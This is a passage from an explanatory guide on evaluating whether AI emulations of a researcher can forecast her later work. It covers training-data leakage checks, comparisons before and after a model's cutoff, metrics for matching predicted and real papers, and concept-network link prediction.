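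These leaks can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. The team measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions, a model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages graded 3 or 4. The team had chosen questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

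El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web. The search program must also be old, because a live search engine ranks pages by what matters today. For a single researcher, a simple keyword search of a fixed folder of papers from before the cutoff date might be enough.

### Dating the claims in an answer

Leaks may also show up in the reasons a model gives for its prediction. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) check those reasons one at a time in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*.

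1. A language model splits the explanation into single claims.
2. The system searches for the date when each claim first became public knowledge. A claim from after the cutoff date counts as leaked.
3. The system reruns the forecast with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one affects the prediction. The result is the claim's Shapley value: the average change it makes across all the orders in which the claims could enter the explanation.
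4. The leakage rate is Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|, where φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim leaked and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose an explanation contains three claims with Shapley values of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and only the first is leaked. The leakage rate is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, although only a third of the claims are leaked.

The team tried this on 2,769 yes-or-no questions. The answers to 1,942 were known before the models' cutoffs. The other 827 served as a control, because their answers came after the cutoffs and the models could not have learned them in training. The table gives the leakage rates, with the control rates in brackets.

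| | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date given in the prompt | 5.2% (0.6%) | 2.7% (0.5%) | 1.0% (0.2%) |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% (16.7%) | 8.9% (17.0%) | 4.7% (18.5%) |
| Search with claim checking | 1.8% (3.7%) | 1.0% (2.7%) | 0.8% (4.2%) |

The high control rates in the second row must come from the search results. In the third row, the system removes leaked claims, searches again and writes the final answer using only claims that passed the check. This made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

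The date check relies on the model's stated reasons, so it can miss a remembered fact that influenced the answer but wasn't stated. When the task is to predict research, it can also flag a correct prediction as a leak. For example, if an emulation correctly predicts that Okello's probes will fail on negated sentences, the check would flag that claim because its earliest public source is her 2023 paper. A tester should therefore apply the check only to the facts offered in support of a prediction.

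### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Telling the model to disregard everything after the cutoff date does not seem to work, though it would be much easier. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tried this in *The Memorization Problem* with GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. They told the model to ignore any information from after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth in a given quarter had exceeded 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before that date and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its training data ends, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were about five of them.

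Growth figures are an extreme case because they appear in many documents. A model would have more trouble recalling an obscure paper. But even if the instruction seemed to work, the tester could not rely on it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model that answers badly may be working without the later facts, or it may be imitating a forecaster who lacks them. The tester cannot tell which from the answers alone. The same is true of a model fine-tuned to forget, unless the tester can examine what changed inside it.

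Hiding names and dates is not reliable either. The team removed company names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of companies' calls with investors, but GPT-4o still identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For Apple, it also gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time. Anonymous abstracts on an unusual research topic could be just as easy to recognise.

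### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

If a model relies on memory, it should do better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with papers from three language-processing conferences. They asked eleven models to sort papers into four tiers, from the least selective kind of acceptance to a best-paper award. The test had 197 questions about papers from 2021 to 2024 and 122 about papers from 2025. The models worked offline, with files on past papers.

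Seven of the eleven models did better on the later papers, three did worse and one got everything wrong in both periods. GPT-5.2's score rose from 3.5% to 28.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 47.2% to 29.5%.

Memory cannot explain why a model would do better on papers it had never seen. But the result doesn't show that those models were free of leakage, because the later questions may have been easier, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The fall for Gemini 2.5 Flash could likewise come from having no memory of the later papers or from a change in the questions.

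Something else also seems to have gone wrong, because five models scored below 4% on the earlier papers, while random guessing among four tiers would be right about 25% of the time. Some may have run out of steps, which happened in 29% of the 1,759 runs the team examined across the whole benchmark. The offline files also included award tiers for papers from 2021 to 2024, so a model could have looked up the answers unless the team had removed the test papers. In a post about the work, Ye and colleagues call the table a strong argument for testing after the cutoff, because later questions rule out recall. Later questions do rule out recall, but that follows from their dates and would be true whatever the scores were.

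A small difference between the periods is not conclusive either. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a correct topic among its top five guesses 74.4% of the time in earlier periods and 72.8% in later ones. The uncertainty range for the difference ran from 5.3 points in favour of the later periods to 8.5 points in favour of the earlier ones. The periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, so the paper does not claim that the benchmark is free of leakage.

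A better design would compare two models with different cutoffs on the same papers. Suppose one model's training ends in 2022 and the other's in 2024. If the newer model leads by 20 points on papers from 2023 but by only 5 on papers from 2025, greater skill alone is unlikely to explain the larger lead. But this comparison needs many papers. With only Okello's nine, one lucky prediction would change a score by 11 points.

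### What a clean result proves, and the case for waiting

A model that produces a detail nobody could have guessed proves there is a leak, but failure to produce it shows only that this particular question didn't elicit it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe any memorisation test as a lower bound on what the model has stored. If several different probes find nothing, a large leak is less likely, but they cannot put an upper limit on what the model has stored.

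Release dates give firmer assurance, because nobody can train a model on a paper that doesn't exist yet. Haiku 4.5's supposed memory had to be false for the same reason. If a tester downloads a model with public parameters and uses only target work written after the model's release, the model can't have trained on that work, and no probe is needed to show this. This is less certain with a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company may update it.

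A prospective test also keeps knowledge of the later work out of the search results, the question and the choice of researcher. If the tester records the predictions before Okello begins her next paper, no web page can contain the paper's results, nobody can copy its wording into the question, and nobody can have chosen her because the paper became famous. Forecasting researchers already use this approach for public events. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites several live benchmarks with questions about events whose outcomes are still unknown when the model answers.

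The judge will still know the outcome when scoring the predictions. The tester can reduce the resulting bias by fixing the scoring rule in advance and mixing in predictions made for other researchers, without telling the judge which predictions are for whom.

Work already under way is a subtler problem, because a paper that appears in March may have taken a year, and Okello may have described it in a talk that the model has read. If the talk took place before the cutoff date, this isn't leakage, but the model is repeating her plan rather than predicting it. The tester should ask Okello to list her current projects when recording the predictions, and score projects not on the list separately. She should not see the predictions until her papers are out, in case she takes up one of the ideas.

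## How is a predicted paper compared with the real one?

Once Okello's new papers are out, the tester has to decide how close the predictions came. Researchers have no agreed method for this. They have counted shared words, used a language model to grade the similarity or to give a yes-or-no judgement on whether the prediction matches the paper, and measured the probability the forecasting model assigned to the real text. These methods can give very different results for the same prediction, and a yes-or-no judgement can favour vague predictions over precise ones.

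### Four scores for one prediction

Suppose the emulation's predicted title is "Do English truth probes work in other languages?" and Okello's real title is "English truth probes fail on negation in other languages". As before, in the predicted abstract Okello translates her old sentences and expects the probes to work, but in the real study she collected new sentences and found that the probes failed on negation.

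ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that is "English truth probes in other languages", which makes up six of the eight predicted words (a precision P of 0.75) and six of the nine real ones (a recall R of 0.67). The score is

F = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.71,

where 1 would mean identical titles. That is high for a prediction with the wrong result. A correct prediction in other words, such as "Lie detectors built from Anglophone data break when foreign sentences contain 'not'", would score 0. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026), which announces a forecasting benchmark from the research institute Ai2, mentions both problems as reasons to replace such measures.

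An LLM judge can instead read both abstracts and grade their similarity from 1 to 10. It might give this pair a 6, because both abstracts address the same question but give different answers. The grade alone doesn't show which part of the prediction was wrong.

To decide whether a prediction matches the real paper, the judge can score it from 0 to 3 on the problem (P), the method (M) and specificity (S), which is how far the real paper contains the prediction's particular new idea. One benchmark counts a match when P + M is at least 5 and S is at least 2. The prediction of Okello's paper might score 3 for the problem, 2 for the method and 2 for specificity, which would count as a match. The rule doesn't include the paper's result, so the emulation can get the result wrong and still match.

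The last method, which Owain Evans suggested for vintage models, adds up the loss on each token of Okello's real abstract. With logarithms to base 2, the total is in bits:

bits = −Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Each halving of a token's probability adds one bit to the text's total. If the emulation gives the word "fail" a probability of 1/8, that word adds 3 bits. A model trained on the field but not on Okello's own record might give it 1/64, which adds 6 bits. If the whole abstract totals 900 bits under the emulation and 912 under the field model, the emulation gave it a probability 2¹², or 4,096, times as high. Dividing the total by the text's length in bytes gives bits per byte, the unit Levine and colleagues used for talkie. This unit allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers.

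### How LACER grades similarity

A grade from 1 to 10 means little unless the judge has been shown what each number means. The paper behind Ai2's benchmark (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes LACER, a judge that learns the scale from automatically generated examples.

1. The team takes a real paper and one of the earlier papers that most influenced it. The earlier paper, which is related but clearly different, represents a score of 1.
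2. A paraphrase of the real abstract represents a score of 10.
3. GPT-5 writes eight versions in between, changing one aspect at a time, such as the task or the design of the model.
4. Five of these ladders go into the judge's prompt as examples, followed by the pair of abstracts to grade.

The team tested LACER against 250 expert rankings. Five of the paper's authors had ranked candidate abstracts by how close they were to each of ten real ones. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

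| Compared with the experts' rankings | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| LACER | 0.57 |
| Another expert | 0.53 |
| BERTScore (compares embeddings of words) | 0.40 |
| ASPIRE (compares embeddings of sentences) | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 |

LACER put nearly four in five pairs in the same order as an expert, while ROUGE-L did so for fewer than two in three. This doesn't show that LACER is better than an expert. The sample was only ten papers, and the people who designed LACER also supplied the rankings, although they developed it on a separate set of papers.

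Scores also start higher than the scale's definition suggests. With GPT-5 as the judge, influential earlier papers that the real paper built on averaged 4.30, although such papers are supposed to represent a 1. GPT-5's own predicted abstracts averaged 5.66, only 1.36 points higher. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the same two averages were 4.05 and 4.65, a gap of 0.60. The two judges ranked the models similarly, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the judge. A tester who uses LACER on Okello should also report the score of a simple baseline, such as the abstract of her last paper before the cutoff date.

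### What makes a real abstract improbable

Scoring by probability needs no judge, but an abstract can be improbable because of its wording as well as its ideas. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) tested this by gradually replacing words in abstracts with synonyms. (This is the sociologist James Evans, not Owain Evans.) The perplexity settled less than half a standard deviation from its original value, which they take as evidence that it mostly reflects meaning.

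That is less reassuring for a test of one person, because fine-tuning on Okello's 88 documents teaches the emulation her favourite phrases. It may therefore assign her new abstracts a higher probability than the field model does without being any better at predicting what she would study. The tester can reduce this advantage by having another model rewrite the abstracts in the same neutral style before measuring their probability.

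Original work also tends to score badly. Zhang and Evans measured the perplexity of five open models on more than two million papers published just after the models' training cutoffs. Perplexity was higher on average for papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs, such as *Nature*'s 10, and for papers that a panel of 11 scientists had nominated as surprising. Even a good emulation will probably assign a low probability to Okello's most original paper. Its score should therefore be compared with the field model's score on the same paper, because the paper's originality makes prediction harder for both.

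### Where to draw the line for a match

Any yes-or-no score needs a threshold, and a small change in the threshold can change the result a lot. Jiang counted an idea as matching a later paper when the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.96. This is less strict than it sounds, because similarities between texts about AI research mostly fall between 0.91 and 0.98 under this embedding model. With a threshold of 0.93 or below, nearly every idea matched a later paper. At 0.96, 81% of the ideas from a system that searched the literature matched one, compared with 42% from the same model without a search.

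Jiang then scored each idea by the most influential paper it matched. A paper's influence was 0.6c + 0.4v, where c is its citation count rescaled from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. Scoring by influence makes sense for finding promising ideas, but a test of fidelity should leave it out, because Okello also chose to write the papers that nobody cited.

### IdeaForecastBench

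*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced IdeaForecastBench, which uses embeddings only to find candidate matches. An LLM then judges those candidates. The benchmark tests forecasts for whole research topics, but a tester could use the same procedure for one person.

The benchmark covers 52 topics in machine learning, such as medical imaging and reinforcement learning, at 12 monthly cutoffs from July 2024 to June 2025. Each combination of a topic and a cutoff is one of 624 episodes. In each episode, a model receives some of the topic's earlier papers, or a summary of them, and writes five ranked ideas, each with a problem and an approach. The targets are all the papers posted on the topic from the cutoff to the end of the third following month, 313 on average.

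For each idea, the system retrieves the ten later papers with the most similar embeddings. GPT-4.1-mini scores each pair for problem, method and specificity, and the pair counts as a match if it meets the rule described above (P + M ≥ 5 and S ≥ 2). The judge's instructions include four worked examples and a warning against giving marks for a shared topic alone. In one case from an earlier version of the benchmark, a model had predicted a system that searches automatically for jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules) and plans its tactics over several turns. One paper, whose system chose from a fixed set of tactics, counted as a match. Another, whose system discovered its own strategies, got the same scores for problem and method but only 1 for specificity, so it didn't count as a match.

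Each paper can earn credit for only one idea. If aᵢ is 1 when idea i earns credit and 0 otherwise, the two main scores for an episode are

Hit@5 = 1 if a₁ + … + a₅ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Precision@5 = (a₁ + … + a₅) / 5

Hit@5 measures whether any of the five ideas came true, and Precision@5 measures how many did. Their averages over all 624 episodes can differ widely. The table shows four models that worked from a one-paragraph summary of recent papers, which was the best-performing approach for each model.

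| Model | Hit@5 | Precision@5 | Breadth (0 to 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.954 | 0.553 | 6.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.949 | 0.528 | 6.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.756 | 0.297 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.532 | 0.172 | not rated |

The two Qwen2.5 models are small and generally less capable than GPT-4.1, so they are unlikely to be better at predicting the future of machine learning. The last column may partly explain their results.

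### Why broad forecasts score well

Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to rate 832 forecasts from the Qwen2.5 models, GPT-4.1 and their own forecasting system. The rater was not shown any later papers or the name of the model that wrote each forecast. It gave each forecast four scores from 0 to 3, for how precisely it stated its problem, its method and its setting, and for how testable it was. Breadth is 12 minus the total, so a completely vague and untestable forecast scores 12.

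The Qwen2.5 models wrote much broader forecasts than GPT-4.1, and broader forecasts matched more often. The team sorted the forecasts into four groups by breadth. From narrowest to broadest, the shares that matched were 0.205, 0.229, 0.347 and 0.406. Many more papers could fulfil a forecast of "more reliable medical imaging" than one that names a scan, a disease and a method.

This becomes a large advantage when a model gets five guesses and only one has to match. If each guess matches independently with probability p, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is 0.68 for guesses as narrow as the narrowest group and 0.93 for guesses as broad as the broadest. Guesses about one topic are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model could reach a very high hit rate by being vague.

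Breadth correlates only weakly with matching (0.17), and the broad forecasts came mostly from certain models, which may differ from GPT-4.1 in other ways. Li and colleagues say they cannot estimate how much of the Qwen2.5 lead comes from breadth. Small models also don't always score high, since Qwen3.5-9B did worst.

Raising the required specificity mark from 2 to 3 doesn't solve the problem of vague forecasts. Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 on Hit@5 fell only from 19.2 to 16.3 points, because the mark measures how fully a paper carries out the forecast, and a paper can fully carry out a vague one. The same change cut Qwen3.5-9B's Hit@5 from 0.532 to 0.050, so a hit rate means little unless the exact matching rule is given with it.

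A vague prediction can do worse when papers are matched by the similarity of their embeddings. One of Jiang's systems proposed a game-theoretic framework for aligning several AI agents. An LLM judge rated the proposal 8 out of 10 for quality, but no later paper's embedding was close enough to count as a match. This is probably because the abstract of a paper about one particular experiment seldom has an embedding very close to that of a general proposal, whereas an LLM judge can recognise the experiment as an instance of the proposal.

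### Do people agree on what counts as a match?

Raw agreement can be misleading when most pairs obviously don't match. In IdeaForecastBench, two LLM judges gave the same verdict on 95% of pairs for GPT-4.1's summary-based forecasts, but two judges who almost always said no would also agree most of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two judges had a kappa of 0.54, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 89% agreement.

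Human annotators agreed with each other much less. In a study of an earlier version of the benchmark, eight annotators labelled 340 pairs of forecasts and papers without seeing the judge's verdicts. On the 30 pairs labelled by at least two people, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.135, barely better than chance. The annotators had only brief instructions, while the LLM judge had a detailed rubric with examples, so better guidance might have improved their agreement. The study also used different forecasts and a different judge, so its figures can't be used to correct the current scores. Still, such low agreement gives little reason to treat a single verdict, from a person or a model, as the truth.

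An earlier attempt shows that a judge can easily look more accurate when the person checking it sees its reasons. One expert labelled 80 pairs, reconsidered any disagreements after reading the judge's reasons, and ended up accepting 36 of its 40 matches. When people labelled pairs without seeing the verdicts, they accepted an estimated 46% of the judge's matches. Anyone checking the scores for Okello should therefore settle on their labels before seeing the judge's verdicts.

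There is more evidence on whether LLM judges can rate the quality of ideas, but it is mixed. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated 72 ideas, and their ratings correlated on average at 0.57 with one another and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. Liu and colleagues found similar figures with two experts and 50 proposals. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a much larger comparison with 25,139 expert ratings, reports that automated judges agree only weakly with experts. LLM judges often gave nearly identical, middling ratings for novelty.

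Rating a predicted paper's quality is also a poor substitute for checking whether it matches a real one. Ideas from Jiang's literature-searching system that an LLM judge rated as more novel were somewhat less likely to resemble influential later papers (correlation −0.29).

### Scoring one researcher's papers

These results suggest that anyone testing an emulation should fix the number of guesses in advance and give every baseline the same number. If each guess has an independent 10% chance of matching, the chance of at least one match is 27% with three guesses and 96% with thirty.

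The tester should also have someone rate how specific each prediction is before the target work appears, or at least before the rater sees it. Afterwards, the tester can apply the same matching rule to papers by other people in the field. If a prediction of "more work on probes" matches one in four of those papers, a match with Okello's next paper provides only 2 bits of evidence (log₂ 4). If the prediction about other languages matches one in 256, a match provides 8 bits. This comparison works only if the judge doesn't know which papers are Okello's.

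Finally, the tester should score the parts of a prediction separately:

| Part | Prediction | Okello's paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Truth probes | Truth probes | Right |
| Question | Do English probes work in other languages? | The same | Right |
| Method | Translate old test sentences | Collect new ones from native speakers | Partly right |
| Result | They work equally well | They fail on negated sentences | Wrong |

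Ajith and colleagues first tried FacetScore, in which a language model compares two papers by grading them from 1 to 5 on purpose, mechanism, evaluation and type of contribution, then averages the grades. They chose LACER instead because it agreed better with the experts, but a tester who wants to know what an emulation got right could still use FacetScore's separate grades.

Separate scores can differ considerably. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, scored a generated proposal by its best match among the ten most similar later papers:

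FAS = max s(proposal, paper),

where s is an LLM judge's similarity grade. They also graded hypotheses, methods, claims of novelty and experimental plans separately. Their best model scored 71.4 out of 100 for hypotheses but only 56.7 for experimental details. It had received a research question taken from a real later paper, which probably made the hypothesis easier to guess. Taking the best match also raises the score as the number of later papers grows, so the tester should compare the emulation and its baselines on the same papers.

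### Good predictions that the researcher never pursued

A prediction can be sensible, and even typical of Okello, but match none of her later papers because she chose another project. Several benchmark papers acknowledge this. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees the earlier papers that a real paper built on, and succeeds if any of its ten ideas has a similar problem, method and contribution to the real paper. It calls the score conservative, because the same earlier papers can inspire several worthwhile projects. Jiang points out that an idea with a score of zero may need more than 30 months to appear, or may have appeared outside the collection of papers searched.

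The effect could be large for a single researcher. Suppose that at the end of 2022 Okello has ten equally attractive projects in mind and time for three, so she picks three at random. A perfect emulation would choose at random from the same ten. On average, only 0.9 of its three picks would match hers, and 29% of the time none would. The best achievable score would be about 30% on average, so a tester who expected a score near 100% would reject a perfect emulation. Nobody knows how many such projects a real researcher has, which is another reason to judge an emulation against baselines instead of a perfect score.

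Scoring by probability handles this better. An emulation that gives each of the ten projects a 10% chance gets a penalty of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, whichever one Okello picks. One that is almost certain of the wrong project gets a much larger penalty.

In a yes-or-no score, an idea Okello didn't pursue should count as a miss, however good it is. Otherwise a capable model that knew nothing about Okello could pass by proposing good ideas. Wang and colleagues had experts compare their model's proposals with ones derived from published papers on the same questions. The experts preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the paper-based one 25 times, with 10 ties. If a general model can do that well, a good idea is weak evidence that a model emulates Okello faithfully.

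After scoring, the tester can examine the unmatched predictions separately. Okello could read a shuffled list of them, some from her emulation and others from the field baseline or from emulations of her colleagues, and mark the ones she had considered or started. Old drafts and grant applications would be better evidence than her memory, since people may wrongly believe they had already thought of a good idea. If she had considered many more of her own emulation's predictions than of the others, the emulation would have captured something about her that her published papers could not show.

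## How well do word embeddings and concept networks forecast later discoveries?

Simple programs that track which words and concepts appear together can forecast fairly well which ideas researchers in a field will combine next. They succeed largely because popular concepts stay popular and most new combinations join concepts that were already close. They are much worse at predicting which combinations will matter, and most have no way to represent what researchers will find. Because they need little computing power, a tester can train them from scratch on dated abstracts and repeat the test at many cutoff dates.

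### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Some articles reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. Others reported that fish oil reduces blood thickness and platelet clumping. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson made the connection by going through article titles by hand. The method became known as literature-based discovery. If some papers connect A with B, and others connect B with C, then A and C may be related even though no paper mentions A and C together.

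A clinical trial soon supported the idea, as Swanson (1989) reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. Doctors gave 32 patients capsules of fish oil or olive oil and timed how long they could stand the cold before an attack. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

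Swanson predicted a medical benefit, not what doctors would study next. The trial's summary gives its own reason for expecting that benefit, these fatty acids' effect on blood vessels, so the doctors may have had the idea independently.

Programs have since had trouble singling out fish oil. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program that counted shared connections ranked it 1,025th for Raynaud's. In *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, a replay using only records from before 1986 ranked it between 45th and 141st, depending on the settings. A test that accepted only the top ten guesses would have counted Swanson's discovery as a miss.

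Researchers who test a program on one famous past discovery may also keep adjusting it until it gives the right answer, a common mistake in backtesting. *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026) notes that several reviews have criticised the field's evaluations as weak, and that this criticism has led to larger tests with cutoff dates.

### Ranking materials by the words around them

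An early large test of this kind came from materials science. For *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues collected 3.3 million abstracts and kept the 1.5 million about inorganic materials. They wanted to predict thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity.

1. They took only the abstracts published before a cutoff year.
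2. They trained Word2vec, a small neural network that learns to predict the words near a given word. This gives each word or chemical formula an embedding of 200 numbers. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar embeddings, so the five materials closest to one well-known battery material were all battery materials too.
3. They ranked materials by the cosine between their embedding and that of "thermoelectric", leaving out any that had already appeared in an abstract with a thermoelectric keyword.
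4. They took the top 50 and checked how many appeared with such a keyword in later years.

They repeated this for 18 cutoffs from 2001 to 2018. On average, a material in the top 50 was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be the subject of thermoelectric research within five years. Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, though, because many materials are plainly unsuitable. Most good thermoelectrics need a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have. Compared with random materials that had a band gap, those in the top 50 were three times as likely to be studied.

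Of the top five predictions from the 2009 cutoff, one, CuGaTe₂, was in the literature by 2012 and is now among the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested two others about eight or nine years after the cutoff. Nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements. A material can therefore count as a miss because it is impractical, even if it is a good thermoelectric.

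Separate evidence suggests that the rankings reflect physical properties as well as research trends. The team checked the ten highest-ranked candidates from the full collection against physical calculations of their power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance. The ten had an average calculated power factor 3.6 times that of all the candidates.

The list of "unstudied" materials was less reliable. The team searched the literature by hand for the first 150 predictions from the full collection and found that researchers had already studied 48 of them as thermoelectrics, in papers outside the collection. Some successes in the historical tests may also have been materials that somebody had already studied. Embeddings also vary with their training text, as Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026) warn in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*, so a result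 from one collection needs checking on another.

### Predicting links between concepts

Another approach turns the literature into a network whose nodes are concepts, such as "neural network" or "phase transition". If a paper mentions two concepts in its title or abstract, an edge with the paper's publication date joins them. The forecasting task, called link prediction, is to take the pairs that have no edge at the cutoff date and rank them by how likely they are to get one later.

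The usual score is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that did link ranks above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Suppose a program scores five pairs from Okello's field:

| Pair | Score | Linked later? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe and translation | 0.9 | Yes |
| Truth probe and protein folding | 0.6 | No |
| Truth probe and negation | 0.4 | Yes |
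| Jailbreak and crop yield | 0.3 | No |
| Tokenizer and volcano | 0.1 | No |

Two linked pairs and three unlinked ones give six comparisons. "Translation" ranks above all three unlinked pairs and "negation" ranks above two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

The best-known contest of this kind is Science4Cast, held in 2021 to forecast AI research. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*. They built a network of 64,719 concepts and nearly 18 million edges from 143,000 AI papers, and entrants ranked 10 million unlinked pairs of concepts by how likely they were to become linked. Across ten methods and forecasts of one, three and five years, the highest AUC was 0.93. The best methods used hand-designed features, such as how many neighbours two concepts share and how fast each is gaining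 new ones, and they outperformed methods that learned features from the network.

The AUC rose above 0.99 when a link counted only if at least three papers made it. Krenn and colleagues looked for leaks and duplicated data but found nothing that explained the high score. It may be high because pairs that quickly attract several papers usually involve very popular concepts, which are easy to identify in advance.

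The set-up leaked later information in one way, because the list of concepts came from papers up to 2020 and could include terms that hardly anyone used at the earlier cutoffs. A forecaster working at the time would have had to think of those terms before linking them to anything.

### What a high AUC can hide

Popularity alone gives a good score. One Science4Cast method added up the edges that the two concepts in a pair already had. It needed no training and still beat some of the machine-learning systems.

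*Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can happen. A concept with 100 edges is 100 times as likely to turn up in a randomly chosen edge as a concept with one. Tests usually form unlinked pairs by choosing concepts at random, so most concepts in those pairs are obscure. A program can therefore use popularity to tell linked pairs from unlinked ones without learning which concepts belong together.

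The team tested 26 methods on 90 networks of many kinds, hiding some existing edges and asking each method to find them. Scoring each pair of nodes by the product of their edge counts gave an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th. When the team chose unlinked pairs whose nodes had as many edges as those in the linked pairs, the same method fell to 0.54 and ranked last. According to *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity indices* (2026), two later studies also traced the bias to the design of the test.

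In a forecast, popularity is legitimate evidence, because popular concepts really do gain more new links, but it belongs in the field baseline.

A model with a high AUC can also produce a very long list of wrong predictions. In *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models*, Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues (2025) built a network of about 137,000 concepts from 221,000 abstracts. Their test for 2020–2022 had two million pairs of concepts, only 307 of which later became linked. Their best model had an AUC of 0.94 and found 253 of the 307, but it flagged about 165,000 pairs, or roughly 650 for every correct one. This is still ten times better than picking pairs at random. The team favoured long lists because scientists would sort through the suggestions afterwards. Such a list would be useless for predicting what a particular person will do next.

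In 94.5% of the new links, the two concepts already shared a neighbour, compared with 43.3% of all pairs in the test. Only 17 new links joined concepts that were further apart. A model that used only the network's structure found one of these, while a model that used the concepts' meanings found six. That is a useful gain over earlier work, although 17 cases are too few to measure it precisely.

Marwitz and colleagues then gave ten materials scientists suggestions based on the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists classified 292 suggestions. They found 77 (26%) interesting, 99 nonsensical or impossible to understand, and 107 already known or trivial, and they were unsure about the other nine.

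### Predicting which links will matter

Forecasts of influence depend heavily on forecasts of popularity. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) used 21 million papers to link 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics. For each unlinked pair, they predicted whether papers combining the two concepts would collect a given number of citations, such as 100, within three years. The AUC was above 0.9 for most citation thresholds.

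A pair that nobody studies gets no citations, however, so a model can do well at this task just by predicting which pairs will link. Gu and Krenn therefore ran a second test using only pairs that did link. The model had to separate those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. Its AUC was only about 0.67 on years after its training period, even though leaving out the pairs in between made the task easier. Among all pairs still unlinked in January 2023, the model ranked "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" first, a pairing that Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

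The problem also proved hard on a tougher benchmark, which Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built for *Bridging Concepts* from papers at three conferences on data mining and information retrieval. Half of the concept pairs later linked and collected at least five citations. The other half included many that linked but received fewer. The score was macro F1, which averages the F score from the previous section over the two classes and is about 0.5 for random guessing. Gu and Krenn's method, trained on links from 2022–2023 and tested on 2024–2025, scored 0.58 to 0.61. A new system, in which language models design the features and the classifier, scored 0.62 to 0.64.

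The new system scored 0.68 to 0.75 when trained on other pairs from 2024–2025. Because this training included outcomes from the period the system was predicting, only the lower scores count as a temporal holdout test.

### Adding the scientists

None of these networks includes the people who write the papers. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, added them, on the theory that scientists can only combine ideas they have come across. (This is James Evans again.) Their method takes random walks through the literature:

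1. Start from a property, such as "thermoelectric", and pick a random paper that mentions it.
2. Pick a random author or material from that paper.
3. Pick another paper with the same author or material, and repeat.

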